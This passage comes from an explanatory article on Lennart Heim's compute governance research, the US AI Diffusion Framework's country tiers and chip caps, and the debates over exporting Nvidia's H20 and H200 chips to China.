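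Pilz and colleagues described an access effect, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. If a regulator sets a threshold at a fixed amount of compute, increasingly capable models will fall below it. But the same improvements also have a performance effect, giving more performance to everyone who keeps spending the same amount. A company that spends a thousand times as much as its rivals still gets the better model. Leading companies have also raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap.

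Dangerous abilities should therefore usually appear first at a few large developers, and a regulator who watches those developers will see the abilities early. But if performance on a task has a natural ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, smaller developers catch up. A leading developer can also lose its lead by publishing a model.

The larger difficulty is that a future model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon would remain just as dangerous after a better model came out. Pilz and colleagues therefore treated the interval between a leading developer's discovery of an ability and its spread to everyone else as time to prepare. Large developers could use their stronger models to find and fix security flaws before attackers with weaker models could exploit them. This may work for software, but in biology, they warned, attackers may have such an advantage that even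 a much better model would not be enough for defence, and governments might have to restrict the spread of the ability itself.

Heim acknowledged this limit in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. Compute governance could not be expected to keep others from reaching a given level of AI forever, and Heim claimed only that it "buys us a couple of more years", perhaps ten to thirty.

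## RAND, the US chip rules and independent work

Heim moved from GovAI to RAND sometime between May 2024 and January 2025. The author page at Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, lists Heim as an associate information scientist at RAND. Heim led compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and taught AI policy as a professor at RAND's graduate school.

Much of the centre's work concerns competition with China. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, for instance, argued that the United States should worry less about reaching human-level AI first and more about spreading AI through its economy. RAND paid for that paper from its operating income and philanthropic gifts. The centre later became the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND (2026) used the new initials in a study of how countries adopt American and Chinese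 models, and stated that donors have no influence over its findings.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

Before 2025, the United States refused to let advanced AI chips go to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and required licences for some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, published the next day, described the rule as an attempt to use compute to influence how AI spreads between countries. Heim also went through the details on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast.

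The rule sorted countries into three groups. The first, the United States and 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. The third, which included China and Russia, could buy none. All other countries, including close American partners such as Poland, Israel and Switzerland, were in the second group and could buy chips only under conditions.

A buyer in the second group could place small orders without a licence, or apply for a licence that counted towards its country's cap. For bigger orders, the company running the data centre had to become a "validated end user", which meant accepting security checks and regular reporting in return for a much larger allowance.

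The caps are in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,840. The older H100 has the same processor and differs only in its memory, so the same figure serves for both. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text, sets the country cap at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

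790,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips.

The other limits convert in the same way.

| Limit | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | 1,580 million | 99,700 |
| Validated company from the second group, per country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,700 |

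These results match the rounded numbers in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The country cap was sizeable. For comparison, Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who appeared on the podcast with Heim, pointed out that the US government's newest supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons had 44,000 graphics chips. Chips belonging to validated companies did not count towards the cap, so a country's total could exceed it.

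Cloud companies from the first group of countries had the easiest route. A company such as Microsoft could get a single authorisation to build in any country outside the third group, instead of the licence it had previously needed for each shipment. In exchange, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the first group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Heim assumed officials had chosen these limits knowing that the big companies already met them, so that the rule would preserve the existing distribution of compute.

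The rule also put export controls on model weights, the parameters that training produces. The controls covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. The rule exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, so better open models would have exempted more closed ones. Heim said in January 2025 that no public model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

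The controls on weights address the theft of trained models, the gap that Heim had left open in 2021. The security requirements included windowless server rooms. Companies also had to limit how fast data could leave any system with access to the weights, and to lock down any connection that could leak the whole model within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that means any connection that could carry about 63 kilobytes a second or more.

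### The case for the rule and the objections

Heim supported the rule mainly because controls on China alone were easy to get around. Smugglers could move chips through third countries, and Chinese companies could rent or build data centres in places such as Malaysia. Inspections had not helped much. Goodrich described reports of a data centre that passed an inspection by Nvidia, then had its chips packed up and shipped out by the operators.

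Heim wanted to move the controls from chips to the computing power they supply. Chips are hard to track after they are sold, but a validated company would have a continuing relationship with the US government, account for its chips twice a year and check its customers. It could also show where its chips were by measuring how long they took to respond to a signal from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves the chip is nearby.

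The rule partly closed the rental gap. It barred validated companies from training the largest closed models for customers based outside the first group, but did not restrict most other rentals. Heim acknowledged that Chinese companies could still remotely use chips located abroad.

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Nvidia argued in its statement that America had built its lead because the government left the design and sale of ordinary computers to the market. Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, and the Semiconductor Industry Association said it would hurt American chip makers. Nvidia had an obvious interest because, according to Fortune, it earned more from chip sales abroad than at home.

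Heim could not tell how much of the protest reflected real losses. Companies had never campaigned so publicly against export controls, and a change of president gave them a good reason to try. But Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, another guest on the podcast, thought Nvidia would lose sales. The West was short of data centres, so Nvidia could not redirect every chip that the rule kept out of the second group.

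Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all US allies, complained instead that the rule risked dividing the EU's single market. Turkel argued in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. Heim later replied to such complaints that the rule was about national security, not trade. National security is a reason to accept some damage to trade, but it doesn't explain why chips in Poland, a NATO member, would be a greater security risk than chips in Ireland.

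CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* better explains why the rule was so broad. Washington couldn't police every data centre, so it tried to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China. This would justify caps on friendly countries even if their governments were entirely trustworthy.

Critics also warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Heim looked for evidence of this in a database of about 700 AI systems, 260 of which had hardware information, and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. This was reasonable evidence that China couldn't yet fill the gap, though a database of trained models is weak evidence of which chips governments and companies abroad would buy to run them. Heim thought the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed the situation wouldn't change.

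Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies never had to comply, so it is unknown whether Nvidia would have lost the sales it feared losing or whether the validation scheme would have reduced smuggling.

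### Chinese models and American compute

A week after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well on reasoning problems. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how quickly Washington's confidence turned to doubt. The United States had just tried to control the spread of AI by restricting access to chips, and then a Chinese developer made advanced AI much cheaper to build. Export controls look much less useful if clever engineering can make up for missing chips.

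In a 2025 RAND commentary, Heim predicted that China would probably match the capabilities of American models that year despite the controls. But Heim argued that America's larger advantage was in total compute, which a comparison of the best models at one moment misses. A country with more compute can serve more users, run more experiments, support more AI companies and let each model work for longer on a problem. DeepSeek's success is therefore compatible with Heim's position, and is a stronger objection to the claim that controls would stop China from building a leading model.

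Heim's case that a lead in compute matters even when the models are equally good depends on AI being widely used. One impressive model needs a limited amount of compute, but serving millions of people all day takes far more, especially when the model generates thousands of words of reasoning before each answer. If AI turned out to matter mainly through a few breakthroughs by a few systems, an advantage in total compute would count for less.

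Estimates for 2025 and 2026 support Heim on the size of the lead. In August 2025, he cited an official American figure of 200,000 Huawei AI chips a year, against around 10 million from American companies. That is about 2%, before allowing for the lower quality of Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put China's output at 1% to 4% of America's in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. It estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. These are forecasts, and assuming no smuggling makes the American lead look larger.

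Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argued in April 2026 that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI. Heim would probably agree, since he has repeatedly said that Huawei's chips would improve and that China would keep trying to make its own. The disagreement is over whether delaying China's progress in the meantime is worthwhile.

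### The H20 and the H200

The next dispute was about selling chips directly to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the American limits of 2023, which restricted a chip's processing speed but not its memory speed. The H20 was about seven times slower than an H100 at calculation but could read data from memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second. Heim had said in January 2025 that the controls needed to cover the H20. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April, then let Nvidia sell the chip that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

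In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025, Heim disagreed with President Trump's description of the H20 as obsolete, because memory speed matters so much for running a model. A language model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each token. If they take up 80 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 50 times a second, so it can produce at most 50 tokens a second for a single user. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reads 3.2 terabytes a second, could produce at most 40. Models that reason at length before answering made the H20 even more useful. Heim had written in 2021 about processors that sit idle while they wait for data, and the H20 dispute made that engineering point directly relevant to trade policy.

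Heim cared even more about the number of chips. Nvidia reportedly expected to sell about a million H20s, five times Huawei's annual output. Sales of a few thousand, or even 200,000, would have been, in his words, "a vastly different debate".

Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese developers would go on using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and Huawei would have fewer customers to fund the development of better chips. Heim granted that Huawei's software would improve more slowly with fewer users, but thought the effect was too small to justify the sales. He argued that China regarded its chip industry as essential and would support it anyway, and that its factories were also improving by making phone processors. Switching away from CUDA was painful, he thought, but only had to happen once, as Google had shown by moving to its own chips.

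As in the 2023 paper with Egan, Heim preferred renting computing power to China, which was legal at the time, over selling it chips. American companies would still make money, and they could cut off a customer with military links. Heim was also willing to accept H20 sales in exchange for a real security concession from China, but called a 15% share of the revenue "just money" and did not count it as such a concession.

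Heim admitted that the argument depends on a guess about timing. Chips improve so fast that an H20 will hardly matter in five or six years. If AI has not become decisive by then, selling the H20 will have done little harm and earned Nvidia a lot of money. Heim thought AI could well be a very big deal within three or four years, and he gave priority to reducing the worst risks.

By December 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic chip makers. The ban supports Heim's claim that China would pursue self-reliance whatever America sold. But he had also expected Chinese companies to buy huge numbers of H20s despite official discouragement, and the ban made that much less likely.

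That month the administration decided to allow exports of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Institute for Progress estimated that unlimited sales could shrink America's advantage in new compute for 2026 from at least 21 times to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and how well American companies used their newest chips.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* reports that, under the rules that followed in January 2026, the Commerce Department would consider licences case by case and cap shipments to China in relation to US sales. Heim had asked for a limit on quantity, but one tied to US sales can still allow a great many chips. He had also said in August that a chip for China should be several generations old and perhaps seven times worse than the best, but the H200 was only one generation behind.

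Exports can also reduce the supply of chips in the United States. In a later analysis, the Institute for Progress estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. Because each B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained. This assumes that manufacturers can't increase memory production at all, so it is best read as an upper estimate.

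### Independent work

Heim left RAND between December 2025 and May 2026. By May, Heim was an independent researcher in Washington, working on China's semiconductor industry, on how society can adapt to more capable AI, and on using AI to do some AI policy research. Heim was still deciding on a next major project, regularly advised governments and AI companies, and remained an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

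Several author pages are out of date. Heim's page at Just Security still listed RAND as his employer in July 2026, and his page at The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, still did in August.
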